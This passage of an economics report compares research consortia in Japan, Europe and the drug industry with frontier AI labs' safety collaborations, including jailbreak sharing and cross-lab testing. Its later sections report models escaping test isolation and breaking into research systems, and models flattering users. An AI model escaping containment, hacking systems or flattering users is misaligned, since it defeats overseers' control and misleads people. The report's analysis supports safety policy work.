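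The study measured rivalry by the share of a company's product markets in which it met a given consortium partner. A company that sells in ten markets and meets a partner in two of them scores 0.2 for that partner. The average score was 0.17. For a subset of 53 consortia, the study also included research managers' ratings of how basic the work was, on a five-point scale.

The table shows the estimated effect on patents in the consortium's field when each characteristic is one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between consortia.

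| Characteristic | Difference | Effect on patents | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar technologies | 0.21 | +22% | 0.950 (0.260) |
| Rivalry in product markets | 0.17 | −10% | −0.625 (0.315) |
| Basic research | 0.54 | +33% | 0.534 (0.122) |

Consortia therefore did better when their members had more to learn from each other and competed less for customers, as the theory predicts.

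The result on spillovers is the stronger of the two. It held up when Branstetter and Sakakibara compared the same company in different consortia and different companies in the same consortium. In that test, the effect of rivalry was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Among the 53 consortia with managers' ratings, it was positive, though also not significant. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that their measure of rivalry may be less accurate. The evidence that rivalry hurts results is therefore only suggestive.

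Consortia doing basic research did best, even after adjusting for how centralised they were and how many industries they drew on. One reason may be that companies can cooperate on research far from the market even if their current products compete. But the ratings came from managers looking back at projects that had ended or nearly ended, and knowing the results may have influenced their answers. "Basic" also means basic relative to other Japanese consortia, few of which were as speculative as the Fifth Generation.

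Frontier labs are similar in both technology and products, so the first two findings imply opposite effects for a consortium of them. Suppose a group of labs scored 0.9 for technology and 0.7 for rivalry, near the top of the range for both. By the estimates in the table, similar technology would raise patents by 50 percent compared with an average consortium, and rivalry would reduce them by 28 percent. Combined, the group would produce only about 8 percent more patents than average. Labs could do better by pooling only work on risks that customers cannot see.

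The size of a consortium's budget made surprisingly little difference, and Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that design seems to matter more. However, they had to assume that each consortium divided its budget equally among members and years. They also knew from interviews that companies often ran their own parallel projects when a technology looked profitable, but they could not measure that spending. These measurement errors could hide much of the effect of money.

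### Why companies joined and what they spent

Mariko Sakakibara distinguishes two motives for joining a consortium. Companies may want to share costs, by dividing an expensive job and avoiding duplicate work, or to share skills, by learning what the others know. In her survey, cost-sharing mattered more when members had similar abilities or the project was large, and skill-sharing mattered more when their abilities differed.

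A company's research spending was more likely to rise when skill-sharing was a relatively important motive. In company accounts, too, members spent more on research when their partners had different technical knowledge or came from different lines of business. Sakakibara's explanation is that they had more to learn from such partners and less reason to fear them as competitors. She also built a model in which companies must do their own research to learn from partners, and tested it on 267 Japanese companies over 13 years.

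This may be consistent with the finding that similar technologies led to more patents, because spending and patents are different measures. A company may have to spend more to learn from an unfamiliar partner, and much of what it learns may lead to patents outside the consortium's field, which the 2002 study did not count. Labs with similar skills would probably find each other's safety results easy to use, but they would also be more likely to treat the pool as a way to cut costs.

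Japanese companies had other reasons to join. After 1961 the government largely replaced research subsidies for individual companies with support for consortia, so a company that wanted substantial public money had to find partners. Researchers also seldom moved to a competitor, because large companies offered lifetime employment. Consortia therefore spread knowledge that in the United States might have spread through hiring. They might add less where researchers often change jobs and take their knowledge with them.

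Sakakibara received 398 replies from senior research managers who took part in the consortia. They rated the typical project a modest success and did not think consortia were critical to their competitive position. They mentioned benefits such as training for researchers more than commercial products. She also found no clear link between the presence of consortia and an industry's competitiveness.

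### EUREKA and the Framework Programmes

Europe has two main kinds of publicly supported consortium. In EUREKA, which began in 1985, companies propose their own projects, usually fairly close to a product, and seek funding from their national governments. In the Framework Programmes, the European Commission sets the research priorities, invites groups to apply and pays part of the costs from the EU budget. Framework research is usually further from the market.

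The Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI), once EUREKA's largest project, tried to catch up with Japanese and American chip makers between 1989 and 1996. Sigurdson writes that the companies dominated it and that governments were consulted mainly about money. The companies and research institutes paid half of the costs, national governments 40 percent and the Commission 10 percent.

JESSI nearly collapsed in 1991. The Commission cut its contribution, Philips withdrew because of financial trouble, and the other members expelled the British company ICL from important projects after Fujitsu bought it. JESSI did produce new memory chips and a machine for printing circuits, but Europe's share of the world chip market fell during the first half of the 1990s. Letting companies lead therefore did not guarantee commercial success, though Europe's share might have fallen further without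 the project.

*Research Joint Ventures and firm level performance* (Benfratello and Sembenelli, 2002) compared companies in EUREKA with those in the Third and Fourth Framework Programmes. Companies in EUREKA ventures had higher labour productivity and price-cost margins (how far price exceeds cost), but companies in the Framework Programmes showed no clear pattern.

Higher margins are not necessarily good for customers. Suppose a company sells a product for 100 euros that costs 80 to make, a margin of 20 percent. If research lowers the cost to 76 euros, the margin rises to 24 percent. The margin also rises to about 24 percent if the cost stays at 80 euros and the company raises its price to 105 because it competes less with its research partners. Higher labour productivity is evidence that costs fell, but not proof, because economists often measure productivity by the value of what each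 worker produces, which also rises with price.

These results also do not prove that company-led consortia are better. Research close to a product should affect a company's accounts sooner than research that won't be used for ten years. Companies also choose EUREKA projects that they expect to be profitable. These two factors may explain why near-market research looks better in the European study and basic research looks better in the Japanese one, which counted patents instead of profits.

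### Better companies and public money

All of these studies face the same problem as the SEMATECH estimates, which is that better companies may be more likely to join. In Japan, Sakakibara found that companies with stronger research and more experience in consortia joined more often. Governments also prefer strong companies because they want their subsidies to produce results.

In *European Cooperative R&D and Firm Performance*, Aguiar and Gagnepain (2017) partly separated the effect of joining a venture from the ability of the companies that joined. They studied the Fifth Framework Programme (1998–2002), in which the Commission divided money between fields according to social and economic concerns, not technological promise. A company in a well-funded field was therefore more likely to end up in a venture than an equally good company in a field with less money. If companies in the better-funded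 fields later did better on average, the programme probably helped them.

Aguiar and Gagnepain conclude that the programme significantly improved companies' competitiveness, and contrast this with earlier studies. Their findings may differ from Benfratello and Sembenelli's because of the method, or because the programme itself changed between the funding rounds they studied. The newer method is better at separating cause from selection, but its results can still be misleading if a social concern increases both a field's funding and demand for its products. Public worry about pollution, for example, could bring research grants and customers to companies that make cleaner engines.

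Sakakibara and Branstetter found similar results for consortia sponsored by the US Department of Commerce, including larger gains when members' technologies were similar. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports a study by Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura in which Japanese companies' research productivity in robot technology rose by 13 percent after they joined cooperative research with the government. That is larger than the 5 percent in the 2002 study, but it concerns a single field.

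The effect of subsidies is hard to separate from the effect of cooperation. A company that joins one of these consortia gets both partners and public money, and it might have done just as well with the money alone. Branstetter and Sakakibara controlled for each consortium's budget, including the subsidy, but using only their own rough estimates of who spent what. Aguiar and Gagnepain's method doesn't solve this problem, because it uses differences in funding to estimate the effect of the whole programme. To measure the effect of cooperation alone, a government could give some companies the same grant without requiring them to work together.

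## Shared safety science in the drug industry

The consortia in Japan and Europe mostly tried to make their members' products better or cheaper. Drug companies have formed consortia to study how medicines cause harm, while still competing to sell those medicines. These consortia are probably the closest parallel to pooled safety research at frontier labs.

### Why drug makers share what they know about harm

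Drug companies test new compounds on animals before giving them to people. The Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) reports that more than 30 percent of the compounds companies abandon are dropped because they harm animals. Some of those compounds would have been safe for people, since only 40 to 60 percent of harmful effects in animals predict harm in human trials. A better test could save a valuable drug as well as protect patients. Failures cost more when they come late. Paul Watkins, a liver researcher, told The Hospitalist that bad reactions in two or three patients can end a drug's chance of approval late in development.

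Toxicity records from failed compounds have little sales value. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) explains that companies rarely publish them and that journals have little enthusiasm for routine toxicity reports. But the records can still matter to a rival, because the chemical structure of a failed compound may reveal any related compounds the company is working on.

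Companies also need regulators to accept their safety tests. According to the Critical Path Institute's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, companies developed newer tests, but regulators would not accept them as proof of safety, partly because each company used its own methods and nobody had checked those methods independently.

Suppose a company has a new test that saves it $2 million a year in internal decisions. If regulators accepted the test, it would save every company $10 million a year. Regulators want to see results from several companies first, so the inventor would have to share the test with rivals. It would lose $3 million in business because they would also benefit, but it would still gain $7 million instead of $2 million. Full sharing weakened the incentive to do research in the earlier models, whereas here a discovery has most of its value only after rivals have it too.

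### Kidney tests for rats, then for people

The Critical Path Institute is a nonprofit that arranges research between companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2006, its Predictive Safety Testing Consortium set up a kidney group with 16 companies, which worked with academic advisers, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency.

The kidneys have spare capacity, so a drug can injure them before the standard blood tests for kidney damage show a change. In animal studies, researchers can check kidney tissue for damage under a microscope, but they cannot routinely take kidney samples from human volunteers. The group therefore looked for biomarkers, in this case proteins in urine whose levels change when a drug injures the kidney.

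Merck and Novartis identified the new biomarkers, tested them and passed their findings to the other members for further study, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The consortium considered 22 biomarkers and put forward the seven with enough data. In the supporting studies, researchers gave rats substances known to damage the kidney and others known not to, then checked whether the urine tests or the standard blood tests more closely matched the damage visible in the tissue. Between June and November 2007, the consortium sent the two agencies an original submission and eight supplements.

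There was less evidence than the number of companies might lead one to expect. Blank, De Felice and colleagues (2009) reviewed the evidence for the FDA in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity*. The data came from three sites, which tested each biomarker on between five and 16 damaging substances. Only two of these substances, and none of the harmless ones, were tested at all three sites. The reviewers also wanted pathologists to examine the tissue without information that could bias them.

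The agencies nevertheless accepted all seven biomarkers in 2008, after companies used a single application to both for the first time, as Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008) reported. Japan's regulator later accepted them too. The FDA calls this kind of acceptance "qualification", and it lets any company use a biomarker for a stated purpose without proving its worth again. In this case, companies could choose to add the urine tests to the standard ones in rat studies, but could not rely on them as the main check on kidney damage in people.

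Human biomarkers took much longer. In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six urine biomarkers for early trials in healthy volunteers, based on data from this consortium and a second one run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. Researchers can use the panel to compare groups on different doses, but not to monitor an individual volunteer. According to the FDA, the supporting evidence included two observational studies, one of healthy volunteers and one of patients being treated for mesothelioma, a cancer.

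In late 2025 the FDA qualified an enzyme called GLDH as a biomarker for liver damage. The standard liver tests measure enzymes that injured muscle also releases, so a patient with muscular dystrophy can appear to have liver damage. GLDH comes mainly from the liver. The consortium is also seeking approval for another kidney panel. It filed its plan in September 2022, but the FDA did not accept it until December 2024, and the consortium must still submit the full evidence.

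### How eTOX protected confidential compounds

The European eTOX project pooled old toxicity records instead of developing new tests. It ran from 2010 to 2016 with 13 drug companies, 11 academic partners and six smaller firms, on a budget of €18.7 million. Most of the records were on paper or in scanned files, and companies were nervous about letting rivals see them.

The partners gave the database to Lhasa Limited, a British charity with long experience of handling confidential chemical data. They called it the "honest broker". Lhasa signed a separate secrecy agreement with each company, and each company sorted its own records into four classes:

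| Class | Who could use the data |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Non-confidential | All project partners |
| Confidential | The owner, Lhasa, and modellers who signed a secrecy agreement with the owner |
| In-house | The owner only |

A company could also share the results of a study while withholding the compound's structure. Other members could use the results to see how well a blood test predicts liver damage, but not to check whether their own new compound resembled one that had failed. In the April 2014 release, companies withheld the structures of 477 of the 1,214 compounds, or 39 percent.

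Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that, by the end, the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, with structures for 75 percent of the compounds. They credit several things with overcoming the companies' reluctance to share, including the broker, the option of installing the database behind a company's own firewall, trust that grew as people worked together, and the way sharing encouraged more sharing.

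Outsiders got very little for free. The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) describes a public sample of 58 substances and 96 studies, about 1 percent of the total. Outsiders would have to pay for further access, but the fees took into account how much data they contributed, which gave them a reason to contribute.

Each company classified its own records, which delayed the researchers building predictive models. The final report recommends that members of future projects agree early about how much data they will share. The records also used different words for the same findings, so the project had to map 105,000 terms to 7,300 standard ones.

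Companies use the database to compare new compounds with old ones and anticipate which organs might be harmed, and they can sometimes avoid another animal study. One member found that, for more than 15 percent of the compounds, other companies had already worked on the same biological target. Such overlap helps a company judge whether a harmful effect comes from the target or from its particular molecule. It also shows the company what its rivals have tried, so a safety database can contain commercial information.

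### Rare reactions and open genetic data

Some reactions are so rare that no single company sees enough of them. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a company with 200,000 patients would have about 20 cases, while seven such companies together would have about 140.

Seven companies, including Pfizer, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, founded the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium in September 2007 to look for genes that make patients vulnerable to serious drug reactions. MM+M reported that the consortium would begin with liver damage and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin reaction. The first data, on skin reactions, came out in February 2009, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA And International Serious Adverse Events Consortium Release First Data* (2009).

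Unlike eTOX, this consortium planned to make all its data public. It also managed intellectual property so that the genetic markers would stay open to everyone, according to slides by iSAEC (2012). According to the models of research coalitions, companies would then have little reason to pay. Yet Takeda, Novartis and Daiichi Sankyo joined after the launch, as did the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. *Shared Genetic Risk Factors Across Carbamazepine‐Induced Hypersensitivity Reactions*, a study the consortium funded, lists nine drug companies among the consortium's funders at the time. Three founders, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Sanofi, are not on that list. They may have been free-riding, or they may have had other reasons to stop paying. Perhaps several companies paid, even though others could use the results, because the cost was small compared with losing a drug.

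### Sharing control animals

A toxicity study normally includes a control group of animals that do not receive the drug. If a study has one control group and three dose groups, all the same size, a quarter of its animals are controls. Researchers are now trying to replace some or all of these controls with records of control animals from earlier studies, known as a virtual control group. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* (2026) estimates that this could reduce animal use by up to 25 percent.

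This work grew out of eTOX, which shared results for groups of animals. Its successor, eTRANSAFE, shared records of individual animals. The European project VICT3R has since built a large database of drug companies' records on control animals and is trying to establish a method that regulators will accept. These records should be among the easiest to share, because control animals never receive the company's compound and their records reveal almost nothing about it.

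Data on control animals are harder to use than to share, because researchers have to match the animals by species, strain, age, sex and test facility. Companies also use different liquids to deliver their drugs, which leaves fewer suitable matches. Regulators have not yet widely accepted matched data in place of a study's own controls. *GanCtrl* (2026) instead uses a generative AI model to estimate a study's control results from the animals that received the drug. In rat studies, its estimates differed from real controls by less than the normal variation within and between laboratories. If this works more widely, companies may have less need for a large pool of matched animals.

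### What the consortia have achieved

Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hurry Up and Wait* that the FDA had accepted 61 projects into its biomarker programme by July 2025 and qualified only eight biomarkers, four of them for safety. About half of the projects were still at the first stage. After the FDA accepted an initial proposal, applicants took a median of 32 months to write a detailed plan, and the FDA took a median of 14 months to review it, twice its target. Three more qualifications in late 2025 brought the total to 11, five of them for safety, according to AgencyIQ's *With New Incubator, FDA Aims to Bolster Biomarker Capabilities*. The programme is also open to universities and single companies, so these figures are better evidence about the regulator's process than about consortia.

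Europe's record is similar. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 biomarker procedures between 2008 and 2020, nine of which ended in qualification. Three of the nine qualifications went to Bristol-Myers Squibb for its own trials of an Alzheimer's drug, so a company acting alone can get a biomarker qualified when it serves the company's own product.

Use of the kidney biomarkers seems to have grown. *Evaluating the Use of KIM-1 in Drug Development and Research* (2018) found that KIM-1, one of the original seven, appeared more often in drug programmes and research after the FDA qualified it. But the study only compared use before and after qualification, and use of a promising biomarker might have risen anyway. Ravindra, Fader and colleagues (2024) describe how Pfizer used the human panel in trials of two drugs that had damaged rats' kidneys. A company might abandon such drugs if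 it had no way to watch for early damage.

The strongest claim about harm to patients concerns a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), which runs another group of industry consortia, tested how well laboratory and animal studies predict the disturbance, and its results supported an international testing guideline. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)* credits the guideline with largely eliminating unexpected cases from approved drugs. If that is correct, the regulators who adopted the guideline deserve part of the credit, and safety might have improved without joint research.

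None of these studies shows what companies would have done without a consortium, or measures whether members spent more or less on their own safety research. Merck and Novartis had already found and tested the kidney biomarkers, and might have applied to the regulators on their own. The consortium's members have shared data from more than 90 animal studies and more than ten clinical studies, but that count includes any they would have done anyway. The drug industry therefore shows that rivals can share research on harm for many years, but not that sharing increases their total effort.

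### Which conditions hold for AI

Frontier labs have at least as much reason as drug companies to care about each other's accidents. A serious AI accident would probably hurt every lab, whereas a drug company may gain when a competing drug fails.

But frontier labs have no equivalent of the FDA, which can accept a safety test that every developer may then use to help win approval for its products. In the earlier example, a test that regulators never accept saves each company only $2 million. Its inventor would gain nothing by sharing it and would lose some business to rivals. Insurers or large customers could create a similar incentive by requiring a common test, and independent evaluation bodies could help check it, but none of them could keep an untested model off the market.

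Patents also make disclosure safer for drug companies, because a patent protects a molecule even after its structure is public. AI labs rely heavily on keeping their training methods secret. An intermediary like Lhasa could help by holding full records of failures and releasing only what each lab allows. But a lab that reported a dangerous behaviour without explaining how it trained the model would be like a drug company that withheld a compound's structure, because other labs would know what to look for but not how to avoid causing it.

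Drug development is also slower than AI development. The kidney group needed two years to get its tests accepted for use in rats, and the human panel came ten years after that. Kidney biology stayed the same over that time, but an AI lab may release several models in a year, and a test that works on one may fail on the next. AI labs would probably do better to share methods for building and checking tests than to spend years perfecting a single test. They could also copy the FDA's practice of accepting a test for a narrow purpose and widening its use as evidence accumulates.

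Labs might find it easiest to start by sharing records from models they have retired. Like failed compounds, these models have little commercial value, though a detailed record could still give rivals clues about their successors.

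## Collaborations on safety between frontier AI developers

Frontier labs have worked together on safety for about three years, always voluntarily and mostly on small projects. They have exchanged warnings, tests and advice but pooled very little money. None of their main arrangements sets how much a lab spends on its own safety research.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It is a nonprofit that writes guidance on safety practices, supports research and passes information between its members. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. Its director named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026).

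The Forum works mainly on large-scale dangers, such as AI models that help people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. These are good subjects for joint research, by the reasoning in the earlier two-lab example.

To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. These rules keep out companies that would benefit without contributing, but also labs with poor safety records, which may need the help most.

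The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it through fees and sit on its board, according to its *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had split the 2025 figure equally, each would have paid $500,000, the same amount, unadjusted for inflation, that each founder of MCC paid to join in 1982. SEMATECH's members together paid about $100 million a year, though they were running a factory.

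### A fund for outside researchers

The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund set up in late 2023, is the closest thing labs have to a joint research budget. The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum provided the money along with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays independent researchers, so no lab has to send its own staff. The Forum took over management after the original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

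The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second, in November 2025. The average grant across both rounds was about $400,000. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second group was chosen from more than 100 proposals.

One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions for testing whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone use bacteria as a weapon. It is withholding them until a review has considered whether they could help attackers.

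The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. Cohen and Levinthal expected consortia to drift towards work that members can use easily, and ready-made tests fit that description. But the fund must have less than $3 million left, which would not pay for much long-term research anyway.

The Forum's annual report does not give its members' own spending on safety, so only a rough comparison is possible. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, a lab with 20 of them spends $10 million a year on them, about as much as the fund has awarded in total. If labs use 5 percent of their compute for safety, as Gan assumes, a lab with $10 billion of compute a year would use $500 million of it for safety, more than 40 times the size of the fund. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the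 fund is too small to have much effect on total safety effort, whether it adds to the labs' own research or replaces some of it.

The annual report lists only the four founders as corporate supporters of the fund. Amazon and Meta can also use the tests, so they seem to get some research they did not help pay for, although they pay the Forum's fees.

### Sharing vulnerabilities and threats

All the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported. It covers three kinds of information:

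- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including information about who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

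In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said this had helped members make their models safer, but it did not say how many reports they had shared or who had contributed most. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details about how the sharing worked were public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leading labs contribute as much as they receive.

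The agreement is voluntary and protects members' intellectual property. These terms make it easier for labs to take part but limit what they learn from each other, as the withholding of compounds did in eTOX.

The Forum has also begun to standardise how labs judge the information. In November 2026 it published a system for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to the scores that security teams give software flaws. It combines scores for how much ability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gets a model to describe a well-known attack vaguely should score much lower than a single prompt that lets anyone produce working attack code.

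Without a common scale, two labs might rate the same jailbreak differently and work on minor problems before a serious one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December 2026 and says the Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If labs published their ratings, customers could also compare how well each lab's safeguards resist jailbreaks, which would strengthen competition on safety.

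### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab relaxed some of its models' safeguards to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of how often models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes.

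Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

Anthropic published a result that favoured a competitor, which is some evidence that rivals can test each other honestly. Publication also let customers see the results, which is necessary for developers to compete for their trust.

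The exercise covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out. Each lab used tests it had developed for its own models, so some differences in the results may reflect the tests. The labs did not agree on how much either would spend.

Commercial rivalry also hindered cooperation. Wired reported that same August that Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service and cut off its access to Claude, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A lab that wants to keep testing a rival's models may need a separate agreement that stays in force during a commercial dispute.

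Relaxing safeguards for a test has since become riskier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models with reduced safeguards escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab that lends a rival such a model would have to trust the rival to contain it as well as to be discreet.

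Researchers from rival labs also write papers together. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued that reading a model's written reasoning is a useful way to catch bad behaviour, but that changes in training could make it stop working. They urged developers to measure how well this monitoring works and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

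That advice is public, but following it may put a lab at a disadvantage. Suppose a new training method makes a model 5 percent better at its tasks but makes its reasoning unreadable. A lab that rejects the method alone falls behind. The paper describes what labs might lose if reasoning becomes unreadable, but it does not change their incentive to adopt the method. An agreement among labs to reject it might, but that would restrict their products and so carry more antitrust risk than a joint paper.

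### A standards body without the government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay.

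The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a joint safety body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

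*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of 28 September, the companies had not said how it would enforce its rules.

They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a government agency supervises, but a lab could leave a purely voluntary body if it disliked a ruling.

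Hassabis wrote that funding for the testing organisation would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract skilled staff and pay for compute (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). If the three labs do this, their joint budget will be much larger than the Forum's, but it would mainly pay for testing models rather than research on making them safer.

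Common standards could raise or lower the labs' total effort on safety. Suppose three labs test each new model for 5, 10 and 30 days, a total of 45. If they adopt a minimum of 15 days and the most careful lab keeps testing for 30, the total rises to 60. If that lab cuts its testing to the minimum because customers treat all certified models as equally safe, the total is 45 again. If the minimum were 12 days and all three labs did only that, the total would fall to 36. A standard is therefore most useful if it is demanding, or if customers can still see which labs do more than it requires.

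### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

Companies that sign the Accord agree to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

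- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements, and Gan notes that it has no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding.

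The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

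Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies will choose their auditors a month before the internal standards are due, and perhaps before the Standards Authority exists to certify anyone. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor might confirm that a company follows them even though they are weak.

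Ferguson, the FTC chair, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. His presence may reassure labs that the government doesn't object to such meetings, but it doesn't protect them from private lawsuits.

### How the arrangements fit the four regimes

This table sorts the labs' arrangements by the four regimes from the earlier models.

| Arrangement | Shared results | Joint budget | Closest regime |
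|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's information-sharing agreement | Some, in confidence | No | Information-sharing venture |
| AI Safety Fund | Yes, including with outsiders | Only for the fund | Combined venture, on a very small scale |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Yes, published | No | Information-sharing venture |
| Jointly written papers | Yes, published | No | Information-sharing venture |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Incident reports | Possibly, for testing | Depends on its final rules |
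| White House Accord | Not required | No | Independent research with common minimum controls |

In most of these arrangements, the labs share information but set their budgets separately, which weakened the incentive to do research in Kamien and colleagues' model. But that model assumes firms share everything, while the labs mainly exchange warnings and tests about dangers that would hurt all of them. A warning about a jailbreak also gives a lab more work, because it then has to fix its own model. Sharing therefore probably has a small effect on the labs' safety budgets, and the effect could be positive. Checking this would require each lab's safety spending before and after March 2025, which the Forum does not report.

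None of the arrangements is a research cartel. The Standards Authority could come closest to being one if its members began to treat its minimum standards as the most any of them should do.

### What members keep and who is left out

The theory of absorptive capacity predicts that labs need their own safety researchers to use what they get from others. The current arrangements assume that labs have such researchers. The Forum requires a record of safety research and evaluation, and security experts from its member companies wrote the jailbreak rating system. The Accord also requires an internal team, but that team checks controls rather than looking for new safety methods. A company could meet the requirement by moving people out of research.

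Labs withhold a good deal from the public and probably from each other. In March 2025 the Forum proposed that labs publish some results of biological safety tests, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because a detailed result might help someone make a weapon. But a lab could use the same rule to hide an embarrassing failure, and outsiders would be unable to tell why the result was withheld.

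Membership varies between the arrangements:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority plan | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceXAI | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers | No | No | No |

Meta is therefore less of an outsider than it may seem, though it is not one of the three companies planning the Standards Authority. The announcement of the jailbreak ratings included statements of support from every Forum member except Meta, which may mean nothing.

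The absence of Chinese developers is more serious, because a disaster caused by a lab outside these groups would still harm the members. Any developer can read published work, such as the jailbreak ratings, but the most sensitive warnings cannot be published without also helping attackers. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

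Sharing also works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A lab that hears about a new jailbreak can update a model on its own servers, but it can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Warnings would help open-weight developers most before release, when the labs that have the information may be least willing to share it with a competitor.

### Do the standards favour incumbents?

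In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

Smaller labs had a similar complaint about the government's own rules. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not published the framework and that smaller labs were unhappy.

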